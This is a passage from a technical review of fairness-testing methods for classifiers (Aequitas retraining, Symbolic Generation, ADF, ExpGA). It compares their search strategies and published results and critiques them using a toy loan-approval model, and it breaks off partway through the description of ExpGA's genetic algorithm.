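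| Classifier | Estimated share before | Estimated share after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25.15% |
| Plain SVM | 0.33% | 0.12% | 63.54% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30.12% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24.48% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94.36% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 6.06% | 21.58% |

Adding instances equal to about 23% of the training set reduced discrimination by 43.2% on average. The decision tree and the plain SVM, which had little discrimination to begin with, raise this average considerably. For the other four classifiers, the average reduction was about 25%. The random forest had the largest absolute drop, but gender still changed its decision for 6.68% of inputs.

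### Does retraining always help?

The retraining procedure guarantees only that the final model's estimated share of discriminatory inputs is no higher than the original's. If the first retrained model is no better than the original, the loop stops and returns the original. This is slightly weaker than the guaranteed reduction in discriminatory inputs that Udeshi and colleagues claim.

The estimates contain sampling error, so even if retraining had no effect, the new model would have the lower estimate about half the time, and the loop would keep it as an improvement. For the plain SVM, the 95% confidence interval was 0.14% to 0.51% before retraining and 0.09% to 0.14% afterwards, so the intervals touch. For the other five classifiers, the intervals are clearly separate, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop.

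Even if the drop is real, it could have another cause. Udeshi and colleagues report no comparison with models retrained on an equal number of randomly generated inputs, so their experiment does not show how much the discriminatory instances contributed.

The loop does not check accuracy either, so a model that refuses everyone would pass because it has no discriminatory inputs. Quan and colleagues found no discriminatory instances in two neural networks repaired by a different method, because these networks gave the same answer to every input. Retraining on discriminatory instances, by contrast, lowered average accuracy only from 80.4% to 79.9% in their experiments.

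### Where the new labels come from

A discriminatory instance needs a label before it can be added to the training data. The pair check does not provide one, and there is no record to take one from because the person is invented.

Udeshi and colleagues suggest choosing labels by majority vote among several classifiers, but treat labelling as outside the scope of Aequitas. A vote may not help much if all the classifiers learned from the same biased data. If most of them predict a lower income for women, the retrained model will learn the same pattern from the majority labels.

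One way around the problem is to copy each real training record, change only the protected attribute, and keep the recorded label. If that attribute is sex, the training data then contains a man and a woman with the same label and otherwise identical attributes. Any errors or past discrimination in the recorded labels remain.

Quan and colleagues compared this method, which requires no search for discriminatory instances, with retraining on instances that a gradient-based tester had found. Their own tester found an average of about 306,000 discriminatory instances in the original neural networks, 147,000 in those retrained on found instances, and 7,200 in those trained with the copied records. These counts come from one tester and do not estimate the share of all inputs that are discriminatory, but the difference is large.

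## Symbolic Generation: symbolic execution over a surrogate decision tree

For each input, Symbolic Generation queries the model around that input, fits a small decision tree to the predictions, and uses the conditions on one branch of the tree to decide what to change next. Aequitas instead applies the same set of probabilities to every input.

Symbolic Generation combines dynamic symbolic execution, which software engineers use to test ordinary programs, with LIME, a tool that explains a model's individual predictions. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues at IBM Research in India described the method in a 2018 preprint, *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*. A conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*, followed in 2019.

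### Dynamic symbolic execution

Random inputs are often redundant because many of them take the same path through a program. Dynamic symbolic execution uses each run to construct an input that will take a different path. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that takes two numbers, x and y. The program first calculates p, which is x − y if x + y is positive and x + 2y otherwise. It then returns 1 if p is positive and 0 otherwise.

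The tester runs the program on a first input, say x = 2 and y = 3, and records every condition along the way in terms of x and y. The first condition holds because x + y is 5, and the second fails because x − y is −1. The path constraint is therefore x + y > 0 and x − y ≤ 0. Any other input that satisfies this constraint takes the same path.

To reach a new path, the tester negates one condition. Keeping x + y > 0 and negating the second condition gives x − y > 0. The tester passes both conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The solver returns an input such as x = 3 and y = 2. Negating the first condition instead sends the run into the other branch, where p has a different formula, so the tester drops the old second condition and runs the program to find the new one.

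| Input (x, y) | Path constraint | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | x + y > 0, x − y ≤ 0 | 0 | Negate the second condition |
| (3, 2) | x + y > 0, x − y > 0 | 1 | Negate the first condition |
| (−2, 1) | x + y ≤ 0, x + 2y ≤ 0 | 0 | Negate the second condition |
| (−2, 2) | x + y ≤ 0, x + 2y > 0 | 1 | Stop |

Four runs cover all four paths. If x and y were random whole numbers from −100 to 100, about 6% of inputs would take the last path, so random sampling would need 16 draws on average to reach it.

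Larger programs have too many paths to cover. Twenty yes-or-no conditions in a row can produce more than a million paths. A tester that always negates the last condition may use its whole budget on one small part of the program, so the choice of starting inputs and the order of the search both matter.

### A decision tree in place of the program

Symbolic execution normally requires white-box access, because the tester has to read the program's conditions. Even a tester with that access would not find a short list of readable conditions in a neural network. Agarwal and colleagues therefore get these conditions from a surrogate model.

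LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes random changes to an input, queries the model on the changed versions, and fits a simple model that approximates the original model's outputs near that input. Symbolic Generation uses a decision tree as the simple model. The conditions along the input's path from the root of the tree to a leaf serve as its path constraint.

This branch is only an approximation, unlike the path through a program. The solver may construct an input that follows a different branch of the tree, even though the model handles it the same way as the original input. The tree also omits attributes that seem to have no effect nearby. Because LIME draws new samples each time, two trees for the same input may contain different conditions, so Symbolic Generation keeps a list of the path constraints it has already tried.

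Each condition in the tree also has a confidence value, unlike a condition in a program. Changing a low-confidence condition should be less likely to change the model's decision. The search depends heavily on these values, but the preprint gives no formula for them.

### The search algorithm

Symbolic Generation keeps a queue of inputs to test and works through it as follows:

1. Group the training data into clusters of similar records. Add the records to the queue as seeds, taking one from each cluster in turn.
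2. Take the input with the highest priority from the queue and run the pair check.
3. Fit a decision tree around this input and read off its path constraint.
4. If the input is discriminatory, run a directed search. For each low-confidence condition on an unprotected attribute, negate that condition, keep all the others, and solve for a new input.
5. Run an undirected search. Go down the branch from the top. At each high-confidence condition on an unprotected attribute, keep the conditions above it, negate it, drop those below it, and solve for a new input. Stop at the first condition whose confidence is too low.
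6. Add the new inputs to the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty or the number of tests reaches a limit.

Agarwal and colleagues used four clusters. Directed search negated conditions with a confidence below 0.2, and undirected search negated those with a confidence of at least 0.3.

Undirected search works globally by negating a condition that strongly affects the decision, which should lead to a part of the input space where the model behaves differently. Directed search is local. Like Aequitas, it looks for changes that do not alter either decision in a pair, but it uses the tree for the current input to choose which attribute to change.

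Inputs from directed search have the highest priority, followed by seeds and then inputs from undirected search. So once the tester finds a discriminatory instance, it keeps exploring that instance and its descendants for as long as directed search produces new inputs.

### The search on the example loan model

Suppose the first seed is an applicant with income 3, debt 2, no collateral and gender 0. The model refuses this applicant whichever gender the tester enters. If the local tree is accurate, the branch contains two conditions, "no collateral" and "income below 5". Assume both have high confidence.

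Undirected search negates each condition in turn. Negating the first leaves only the condition "has collateral", so the solver can choose any income and debt. Keeping the first and negating the second gives an applicant with no collateral and an income of at least 5. The solver might return an income of 5, which would give a discriminatory instance, but it could also return 9.

Suppose the solver returns an applicant with income 9. When the tester reaches this applicant in the queue, it fits a new tree, where the applicant's branch might have the conditions "no collateral", "income at least 5" and "income at least 6". Negating the last condition and keeping the other two leaves 5 as the only possible income. The next applicant is therefore discriminatory, whatever debt the solver chooses.

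An accurate branch for this discriminatory applicant has the conditions "no collateral", "income at least 5", "income below 6" and "gender 0". It doesn't restrict debt, so the solver can set debt to any value from 0 to 9, and all ten resulting applicants are discriminatory. For an applicant with collateral and a debt of 6, the branch would restrict debt and leave income free, so the tree provides input-specific guidance that Aequitas lacks.

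However, the published algorithm does not use this freedom directly, because it never solves an unchanged path constraint for more applicants. Directed search always negates a condition, and every unprotected condition in this branch matters. Negating either income condition moves the applicant away from income 5, and adding collateral produces a discriminatory applicant only if the solver happens to choose a debt of 6.

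Directed search works better here if the tree is slightly wrong. A tree fitted to a limited sample might also contain the condition "debt at least 4", with a confidence of 0.1, because of a chance pattern. Directed search negates this condition and keeps the rest, which produces an applicant with income 5, no collateral and a debt below 4. This applicant is also a discriminatory input.

### Twelve comparisons with Themis

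Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with Themis on eight datasets. These were German Credit, Adult, Bank Marketing, modified versions of German Credit and Adult from the Themis experiments, and data on US executions since 1977, fraud detection and car rentals. They trained a logistic regression on each dataset and tested 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with a limit of 1,000 tests.

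They first changed Themis to remove duplicate tests, which they considered unintended behaviour. Themis is designed to count duplicates when it estimates a share, but duplicates add nothing to a collection of distinct instances, so removing them makes sense for this comparison.

The table shows how many of the tested inputs were discriminatory. The last two columns divide Symbolic Generation's tests by where the inputs came from.

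| Data and protected attribute | Themis | Symbolic Generation | Seeds | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 166 of 999 | 598 of 1,000 | 1 of 2 | 597 of 998 |
| German Credit, age | 90 of 999 | 359 of 1,000 | 2 of 27 | 357 of 973 |
| Modified German Credit, gender | 44 of 598 | 420 of 1,000 | 1 of 20 | 419 of 980 |
| Adult, race | 70 of 999 | 175 of 1,000 | 24 of 313 | 151 of 687 |
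| Adult, sex | 1 of 990 | 462 of 1,000 | 12 of 77 | 450 of 923 |
| Modified Adult, race | 57 of 999 | 609 of 1,000 | 1 of 1 | 608 of 999 |
| Modified Adult, sex | 7 of 999 | 176 of 1,000 | 2 of 41 | 174 of 959 |
| Car rentals, gender | 198 of 680 | 801 of 1,000 | 15 of 18 | 786 of 982 |
| US executions, race | 2 of 999 | 6 of 1,000 | 0 of 877 | 4 of 22 |
| US executions, sex | 8 of 999 | 31 of 1,000 | 0 of 877 | 29 of 74 |
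| Bank Marketing, age | 0 of 999 | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 984 | 0 of 16 |
| Fraud detection, age | 3 of 999 | 0 of 656 | 0 of 1,000 | No tests |

Symbolic Generation's average success rate was 30.3%, against 6.4% for Themis. The preprint describes this as 3.72 times more successful tests, which means about 4.7 times as many.

The difference is largest for sex in the Adult data, where Themis found one discriminatory instance and Symbolic Generation found 462. At Themis's rate, finding 462 would take about 457,000 random draws, although a rate based on a single hit is very uncertain.

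The method had little success where the seeds contained almost no discriminatory instances. On the fraud data it found none, while Themis found three. The preprint gives the number of tests in that run as 656 in one place and 1,000 in another. Either way, the difference could be due to chance. If 0.3% of inputs are discriminatory, 1,000 random draws would include none about 5% of the time, and 656 draws about 14% of the time.

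### Where the gain came from

Across the 12 settings, Symbolic Generation found 3,638 discriminatory instances. Directed search produced 3,575 of them, or 98%. Another 59 came from the seeds and four from undirected search.

Undirected search generated no tests in ten of the 12 settings. This reflects its low priority more than its quality, since directed search or the remaining seeds used up the budget first. The exceptions are the two settings with US executions, where the tester apparently ran out of seeds after 877 tests without a hit. Directed search needs a discriminatory instance to start, so undirected search must have found the first one in each setting. It had only two hits in 101 tests for race and two in 49 for sex, but these led directed search to another four and 29 hits, respectively.

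Agarwal and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time in four of the settings:

| Setting | Full method | Random seeds | No directed search | Undirected search first, no directed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified German Credit, gender | 420 of 1,000 | 310 of 1,000 | 66 of 603 | 66 of 607 |
| German Credit, age | 359 of 1,000 | 365 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Modified Adult, sex | 176 of 1,000 | 195 of 1,000 | 45 of 994 | 45 of 1,000 |
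| Car rentals, gender | 801 of 1,000 | 803 of 1,000 | 231 of 295 | 254 of 325 |

Without directed search, the average success rate fell from 43.9% to 25.2%. Including the car rental data masks much of the effect, because most inputs there were discriminatory anyway. In the other three settings, the average fell from 31.8% to 7.5%.

Directed search mattered more than training data. When the researchers switched off both searches and tested only the seeds, 25% of training records were discriminatory on average, compared with 12% of random inputs. But with both searches switched on, random seeds did slightly better than training records in three of the four settings. Good seeds help the tester find its first discriminatory input sooner, but directed search then uses most of the budget with either kind of seed. A tester without access to training data therefore loses little on these models, except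 with the modified German Credit data.

There is little evidence that undirected search finds discrimination more often than simpler methods. When undirected search had the highest priority, 1.8% of its tests for age in German Credit found discrimination. The rate for random inputs was 4.6% in the preprint's own test and 9.0% with Themis, and the rate for training records was 7%. On the modified German Credit and Adult data, undirected search produced only seven and four tests, because few conditions had high enough confidence to be negated. On the car rental data, its success rate of 79% matched that of the training records.

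The case for clustering is also weak. In a test on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, taking seeds from each cluster in turn found 45 discriminatory instances after 600 tests, while taking them in file order found 35, a gap that could easily be chance. In the main experiment, the tester sometimes used so few seeds that their order hardly mattered. For race in the modified Adult data, the first seed was discriminatory, and directed search used the other 999 tests on inputs derived from it. The 608 instances it found may resemble each other, since each step changes one condition and keeps the rest.

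### Comparison with Aequitas

The preprint compares Symbolic Generation only with Themis. According to *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021), the 2019 conference version also reports better results than Aequitas. Sharma and colleagues ran their own comparison of the two testers, training several kinds of classifier on Adult and German Credit with gender as the protected attribute and repeating each experiment 20 times. The table gives the average number of discriminatory instances found.

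| Classifier | Adult: Symbolic Generation | Adult: Aequitas | German Credit: Symbolic Generation | German Credit: Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.2 | 90.8 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Decision tree | 225.5 | 112.0 | 239.3 | 18.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 23.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 19.8 | 158.0 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| Classifier designed to be fair | 3.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Symbolic Generation found more instances than Aequitas in eight of the ten cases, though the two were nearly tied for logistic regression on German Credit. Neither tester was better for random forests on both datasets. Aequitas found eight times as many instances on Adult, while Symbolic Generation found 25 times as many on German Credit.

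Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues say they calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the number of runs, but the usual formula divides by the square root of that number. If they did this, the true standard errors are about 4.5 times as large as reported. The gap for the decision tree on Adult could then be due to chance, but the two random forest gaps are too wide for that.

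Symbolic Generation had no advantage on logistic regression, the only type of model in the preprint. This may be because guidance for each input is less useful with such a model. Logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and compares the sum with a threshold, so an attribute with a small weight has little effect for every applicant. Once a tester has learned which attributes these are, it can change them near any discriminatory instance. In the example loan model, by contrast, debt decides the outcome for applicants with collateral but has no effect for the rest. The preprint's experiments include no model of this kind, so they show that directed search beats random sampling but not how much it gains from fitting a separate tree to each input.

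### The cost of a tree for every test

Symbolic Generation fits a new tree for every input it tests, and each tree requires many queries to the model. The success rate excludes these queries because it counts only the inputs that go through the pair check. The preprint reports neither the number of queries nor the running time.

When queries are limited, a method with a low success rate can still find more discriminatory instances. If each tree took 1,000 queries, 1,000 tests would require a million. Random sampling could use the same million queries to check 500,000 people, at two queries each. Even at the rate of one hit in 990 that Themis had for sex in the Adult data, it would find about 500 discriminatory instances, slightly more than Symbolic Generation's 462.

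In *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, which shares two authors with the preprint, Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) call the method "still computationally expensive" and point out that a company may have to pay for every prediction. They instead ran the pair check on a small set of people and trained a second classifier to predict who else the model would treat differently. For logistic regression models, this classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on affected and unaffected people, was above 85%. This approach saves queries, but the classifier's prediction does not prove discrimination as a completed pair check does.

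The solver adds to the running time because it has to find a new input for each negated condition. Sharma and colleagues found that Symbolic Generation was slightly faster on several tasks than their own tester, which applies a solver to a surrogate of the entire model. But *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), whose experiments include neural networks, reports that symbolic execution takes a substantial amount of time. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) describes a tester that also uses decision trees but generates its tests by sampling their paths.

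### When the tree misdescribes the model

An inaccurate tree can only misdirect the search. The pair check always queries the real model, so the tree's errors cannot cause false positives. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* states that building explainers that are both accurate and scalable is an open problem.

Part of the difficulty is that LIME changes attributes at random, which can produce combinations that rarely occur, such as a very young applicant with decades of work experience. A tree fitted to many such examples may describe the model's behavior poorly for real applicants.

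Decision trees also have trouble with models that weigh attributes against each other. Suppose a lender approves a loan if income − debt + gender ≥ 3. Gender changes the decision only if income exceeds debt by exactly 2, as with income 5 and debt 3, or income 6 and debt 4. These applicants lie on a diagonal, but a decision tree usually tests one attribute at a time, so its branches cover rectangular blocks. The block with incomes 5 and 6 and debts 3 and 4 contains four combinations, of which only two are discriminatory. Moving along the diagonal requires changing income and debt together, but directed search negates only one condition at a time.

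Logistic regression produces slanted boundaries of this kind whenever more than one attribute matters. This may be one reason 53% of the directed tests in the preprint's main experiment found no discrimination, even though each started from a discriminatory instance.

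## ADF: an experiment on what the lack of local guidance costs

Aequitas learns one set of probabilities for all inputs, although the attributes that matter can differ from one input to the next. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), which instead computes new probabilities for each input from a neural network's gradients. This requires white-box access, so someone who can only query a model can't use ADF, but its results indicate how much a tester loses by searching without input-specific guidance. The group's longer 2021 version, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, sets out the argument against Aequitas and compares ADF with Aequitas and Symbolic Generation.

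### One set of probabilities for two kinds of applicant

In the example loan model, a discriminatory instance without collateral stays discriminatory when its debt changes but not when its income changes. The reverse is true for an instance with collateral.

Suppose a tester has found equal numbers of both kinds and makes one small change to each, choosing debt with probability q and income with probability 1 − q. Leaving aside changes to collateral and moves beyond the allowed range, it succeeds with probability q on applicants without collateral and 1 − q on those with it. Its average success rate is

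½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever the value of q. Learning cannot improve it. A tester that has spent a long time among applicants without collateral might reach q = 0.9, and it would then succeed on 90% of them but on only 10% of the others. A tester that picked debt for one kind and income for the other would succeed every time.

When one kind of applicant is more common, a single set of probabilities can succeed more than half the time, but only by neglecting the other kind. If 80% of the known instances have no collateral, a tester that always changes debt succeeds 80% of the time and finds nothing new among applicants with collateral. A developer who retrains the model on the tester's output will have few examples from that group. This is why Zhang and colleagues consider input-specific guidance crucial for removing discrimination across the whole input space.

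KOSEI, a modified Aequitas that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, learns no probabilities and instead changes every unprotected attribute in turn. On the loan model it would treat both kinds of applicant equally, but about half of its changes to income and debt would fail.

How much a search loses by using the same probabilities for every input depends on the model. One set may be good enough for a logistic regression, the only kind of model on which Agarwal and colleagues tested Symbolic Generation. ADF's experiments all use neural networks, where an attribute can have a large effect for some inputs and almost none for others, as in the loan model.

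### How ADF uses gradients

ADF also has a global search, which looks for changes that push an input across the decision boundary, and a local search, which looks for changes that leave both decisions in a pair the same.

The global search starts from training records, which ADF first groups into clusters so that its starting points differ. For each record, it repeats these steps up to ten times:

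1. Run the pair check. If the input is discriminatory, save it as a seed and go on to the next record.
2. Otherwise, try the other protected values and pick the version whose output score differs most from that of the current input.
3. Compute the gradient for both members of this pair. If the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected attribute, change that attribute by one unit in the direction that increases the network's error. Leave the other attributes alone.
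4. Move any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest permitted value.

Increasing the error normally moves both members of the pair towards the decision boundary. One is usually closer, so it should cross first, and the two decisions then differ.

Suppose a neural network reproduces the loan model and returns the margin as its score. For an applicant with income 3, debt 2 and no collateral, the gradient points to income, so ADF raises it to 4 and then to 5, where the network approves only gender 1. If the same applicant has collateral, the gradient points to debt, and ADF raises debt to 6 in four steps. The steps have to be small because raising income from 4 directly to 6 would move both versions of the applicant across the boundary together, and the search would miss the discriminatory instance at income 5.

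In the local search, ADF adds up the absolute gradients of the two members of a discriminatory pair. If gₐ is this sum for attribute a, ADF chooses the attribute with probability

P(a) = (1/gₐ) / Σ(1/g_b),

where the sum runs over all unprotected attributes b. It then changes the chosen attribute by −1 or +1, with equal probability.

For an applicant without collateral, a network that had learned the loan rules imperfectly might have g = 0.9 for income and 0.1 for debt. The reciprocals are about 1.1 and 10, so ADF would choose debt 90% of the time. For an applicant with collateral, the two values would swap and ADF would choose income 90% of the time. ADF would succeed about 90% of the time for both kinds of applicant, compared with an average of 50% for any set of probabilities used for both.

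Directed search in Symbolic Generation uses the same idea, but it has to use a fitted tree to estimate which attributes matter, whereas ADF computes the gradient with one backward pass through the network.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a man in the Adult data whose predicted income does not depend on gender. One global step changes five of his unprotected attributes, including his weekly hours, which rise from 40 to 41, and produces a discriminatory instance. In the local search, ADF selects weekly hours with a probability of 61.2%, native country with 13.1%, and every other attribute with 7.5% or less. It lowers the hours back to 40 and finds a second discriminatory instance. An hour more or less seldom affects an income prediction, so this change is safe but trivial. If the probabilities stay about the same, roughly 600 of 1,000 local changes from this seed will alter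 only working hours.

### Twenty-five times as many instances

Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer networks on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing and tested six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They report accuracies of 88%, 100% and 92% respectively for the three networks. The 100% for German Credit was probably measured on the training data, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, report 78% for a six-layer network on that dataset.

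The experiment used the public Aequitas code in its fully directed variant. Each tester generated 1,000 global samples, or 600 for German Credit, then made 1,000 local changes from each discriminatory instance it had found. The table excludes duplicates. Its second column gives the share of discriminatory inputs in a separate large random sample.

| Data and protected attribute | Random inputs | Aequitas: found | Aequitas: success rate | ADF: found | ADF: success rate |
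|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 10.9% | 6,045 | 10.6% | 256,980 | 52.3% |
| Adult, race | 9.8% | 4,737 | 8.7% | 139,179 | 40.4% |
| Adult, gender | 3.1% | 2,930 | 9.1% | 47,644 | 18.4% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.6% | 8,949 | 27.2% | 364,758 | 52.1% |
| German Credit, age | 27.9% | 38,479 | 38.6% | 233,664 | 58.7% |
| German Credit, gender | 7.7% | 4,996 | 15.1% | 73,497 | 23.5% |

ADF's average success rate was 40.89%, against 18.22% for Aequitas, and it found about 25 times as many instances. The figure of 25 is the average of six ratios that range from 6 to 43. In total across the six settings, ADF found 17 times as many instances.

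For age and race in the Adult data, Aequitas did no better than random sampling. Starting its local search from known instances gave it no lasting benefit.

### Where the factor of 25 comes from

ADF's success rate was only 1.5 to 4.9 times that of Aequitas, so most of the difference in discriminatory inputs found must come from the number of inputs tested, which was almost ten times as high for ADF, counting only distinct inputs. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of seeds, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to duplicates, which Aequitas often generates. The global search gave Aequitas 37 to 175 seeds, depending on the setting, and ADF 334 to 872. Each seed led to 1,000 local changes, and the number of distinct inputs per seed was similar, at about 660 for Aequitas and 740 for ADF.

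The seed counts also come from unequal numbers of checks. Aequitas ran one pair check on each of its 1,000 global samples, while ADF followed each record for up to ten rounds. For race in the Adult data, 456 of the 1,000 records led to a seed. The other 544 must have taken ten checks each, so ADF ran at least 5,896 checks in total. Aequitas found 95 seeds in 1,000 random draws, and at that rate 5,896 draws would have produced about 560, more than ADF's 456. On the Bank Marketing data, however, even 10,000 random draws would have produced only about 430 seeds, while ADF found 872 with at most 10,000 checks. Gradients therefore clearly improved the global search on the Bank Marketing data, but apparently not for race in the Adult data.

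When both testers get the same amount of time, the gap is much smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, ADF took 80 seconds on average to find 1,000 instances and Aequitas took 164. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* reports 15-minute runs of both testers' published code, repeated ten times in each of 21 settings. ADF found more instances in 20 of the 21 settings, but its total was only 1.9 times that of Aequitas. On the Bank Marketing data, Aequitas found about 11,000 instances and ADF found 7,900.

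Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of Aequitas and found that it produced more instances per second on average than their tester, which was faster than ADF, though the speed of Aequitas varied widely between settings. The factor of 25 therefore mostly reflects Aequitas having to stop after 1,000 random draws and the few seeds they provide. A user with more time could draw more.

### The same seeds for all three testers

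In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the difference in seeds by starting Aequitas, Symbolic Generation and ADF from the same discriminatory instances. Each local search generated 1,000 inputs per seed, and the table shows how many of these were discriminatory.

| Data and protected attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 216 | 422 | 598 |
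| Adult, race | 153 | 371 | 526 |
| Adult, gender | 189 | 210 | 321 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 221 | 634 | 708 |
| German Credit, age | 448 | 600 | 750 |
| German Credit, gender | 142 | 280 | 337 |
| Average | 228 | 420 | 540 |

This is the best evidence in the study that local guidance helps. On average, ADF found 2.4 times as many instances as Aequitas. Symbolic Generation, which has no access to the gradients, found 1.8 times as many as Aequitas, closing about three fifths of the gap between Aequitas and ADF. These results suggest that Symbolic Generation's trees supply a good deal of local guidance, although *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* lists it with the black-box testers that may suffer from a lack of it.

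Zhang and colleagues also tracked how many discriminatory inputs each tester found as it worked through more seeds. ADF's total rose steadily, while Aequitas's rose more and more slowly, as did the number of distinct inputs it generated. This slowdown would be expected if probabilities learned on early seeds fit later ones poorly. Such a search also tends to repeat itself, since a tester that changes only debt in the loan model soon runs out of new profiles. Wang and colleagues also observed that Aequitas keeps reinforcing its past successes and gets stuck on paths it has already taken.

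However, the released script for Aequitas's fully directed variant appears to reverse the update rule. If Zhang and colleagues ran it unchanged, some of Aequitas's deficit comes from this error rather than from sharing one set of probabilities. A third search that started from the same seeds and chose attributes uniformly at random would have helped separate the two causes, but they ran a random baseline only in their text experiments.

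Wang and colleagues describe their version as reinforcing successful choices, as the published rule does, so it might have settled the matter. In their main experiment, their tester found about as many instances as ADF and 15 times as many as Aequitas. But they also fixed the number of starting points and local changes instead of giving every tester the same seeds. The factor of 2.4 is therefore the closest available estimate of the effect of lacking local guidance, and it may be too high.

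### What the tree costs in time

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Symbolic Generation by running each for 500 seconds, because Symbolic Generation has no separate global phase to supply a fixed set of seeds.

| Data and protected attribute | Symbolic Generation: found / tested | Success rate | ADF: found / tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 544 / 1,290 | 42.2% | 3,453 / 8,202 | 42.1% |
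| Adult, race | 632 / 1,541 | 41.0% | 4,290 / 10,677 | 40.2% |
| Adult, gender | 280 / 1,482 | 18.9% | 4,164 / 22,977 | 18.1% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 842 / 1,385 | 60.8% | 3,587 / 5,911 | 60.7% |
| German Credit, age | 1,574 / 2,752 | 57.2% | 3,923 / 5,771 | 68.0% |
| German Credit, gender | 926 / 3,202 | 28.9% | 4,091 / 14,711 | 27.8% |

The average success rates were almost the same, 41.5% for Symbolic Generation and 42.8% for ADF. Symbolic Generation had the slightly higher rate in five of the six settings, so ADF's higher average is due entirely to the sixth, age in German Credit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ADF had the higher average because a simple explanation of a neural network is far from accurate. The comparison with identical seeds is better evidence for their view, because ADF did better in every setting, by 32% on average.

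The two testers differed far more in speed. ADF tested 6.6 times as many inputs as Symbolic Generation in the same time and found 6.5 times as many instances. Symbolic Generation took 0.16 to 0.39 seconds per tested input, including fitting the tree and solving for new inputs, while ADF took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds.

Symbolic Generation also took nearly five times as long as Aequitas to find 1,000 instances (779 seconds on average), even though its local search succeeded almost twice as often. On these networks, a tester short of time would have done better with Aequitas, because it ran enough additional tests to make up for its poorer guidance.

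The times for Symbolic Generation come from Zhang and colleagues' own version, which they wrote from the description because the original code was not public. The 2018 preprint leaves out the formula for the confidence values, so they had to supply their own. Another implementation might be faster or choose its conditions better. Wang and colleagues also wrote their own version. In a small trial, their tester generated instances about 33 times as fast as Symbolic Generation, which they left out of the main experiment because it took too long.

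A tester may not need fresh guidance for every input. EIDIG, a white-box successor to ADF from 2021, reuses gradient information from earlier steps. Zhang and Zhang, in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, report that it found 19% more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method and was more than twice as fast. According to Wang and colleagues, its success rate is slightly below ADF's because most of its local steps use slightly outdated gradients. The loss is small because neighbouring inputs tend to have similar gradients. If neighbouring inputs also tend to have similar trees, Symbolic Generation could save time by using one tree for several of them.

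### Many instances, but how different?

Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG are the three most widely used test generators in the 53 studies that *Contexts Matter* (2024) examined, so a new generator often has to find more discriminatory instances than they do. Every distinct input counts equally, so if ADF finds the same man at 38, 39, 40 and 41 working hours a week, it has found four discriminatory instances. ADF's local search favours such cases by design, because it tends to change the attributes that matter least to the network.

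Zhang and colleagues retrained each network with a random 5% of the generated instances added to its training data, then estimated the share of discriminatory inputs again by random sampling. The share fell by an average of 57.2% with instances from ADF, 49.1% with those from Symbolic Generation and 45.1% with those from Aequitas. If the instances came from the main experiment, ADF contributed about 25 times as many as Aequitas, for a reduction only 12 percentage points larger. For race in the Adult data, the share fell from 9.75% to 6.15% with ADF, which contributed 29 times as many instances, and to 7.05% with Aequitas.

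Some of this is ordinary diminishing returns, which would appear even if the instances were all very different. But Zhang and colleagues want the instances to be diverse as well as numerous, so that retraining can reduce discrimination in several parts of the input space at once. They consider ADF's clustering of the training records only a coarse way to achieve this and call for finer divisions of the input space.

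## ExpGA and MAFT: local guidance from queries alone

ADF uses a neural network's internals to compute gradients. A tester that can only query a model can get similar information if the model returns a score with each decision, because the score indicates how close an input is to the decision boundary. ExpGA uses these scores to decide which inputs to keep and recombine, while MAFT uses them to estimate gradients.

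### How ExpGA chooses its seeds

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* introduced ExpGA in 2022. ExpGA starts from records in the dataset and uses LIME, the explanation tool also used in Symbolic Generation, to rank each record's attributes by their influence on its prediction. If the protected attribute ranks high enough, the record becomes a seed. The assumption is that if a protected attribute such as gender already influences the prediction, a small change to other attributes may produce a record for which changing gender alone changes the outcome.

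ExpGA's developers set the threshold so that about a fifth of the records would qualify. For German Credit, that meant a threshold of rank 14 out of 20, so in most records the protected attribute was among the seven least influential. ExpGA doesn't check pairs at this stage, so a seed doesn't have to be discriminatory.

LIME ranks every attribute, but ExpGA uses only the protected attribute's rank. It does not use the ranking to choose which attribute to change.

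### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, favours the better ones and recombines them, by analogy with natural selection. In ExpGA, each candidate is one input, encoded as a list of attribute values. The list corresponds to a chromosome and each value to a gene. The seeds form the first population, and each generation then goes through these steps:

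1. **Fitness.** Query the model with two different protected values for each input. The fitness is the absolute difference between the two scores.
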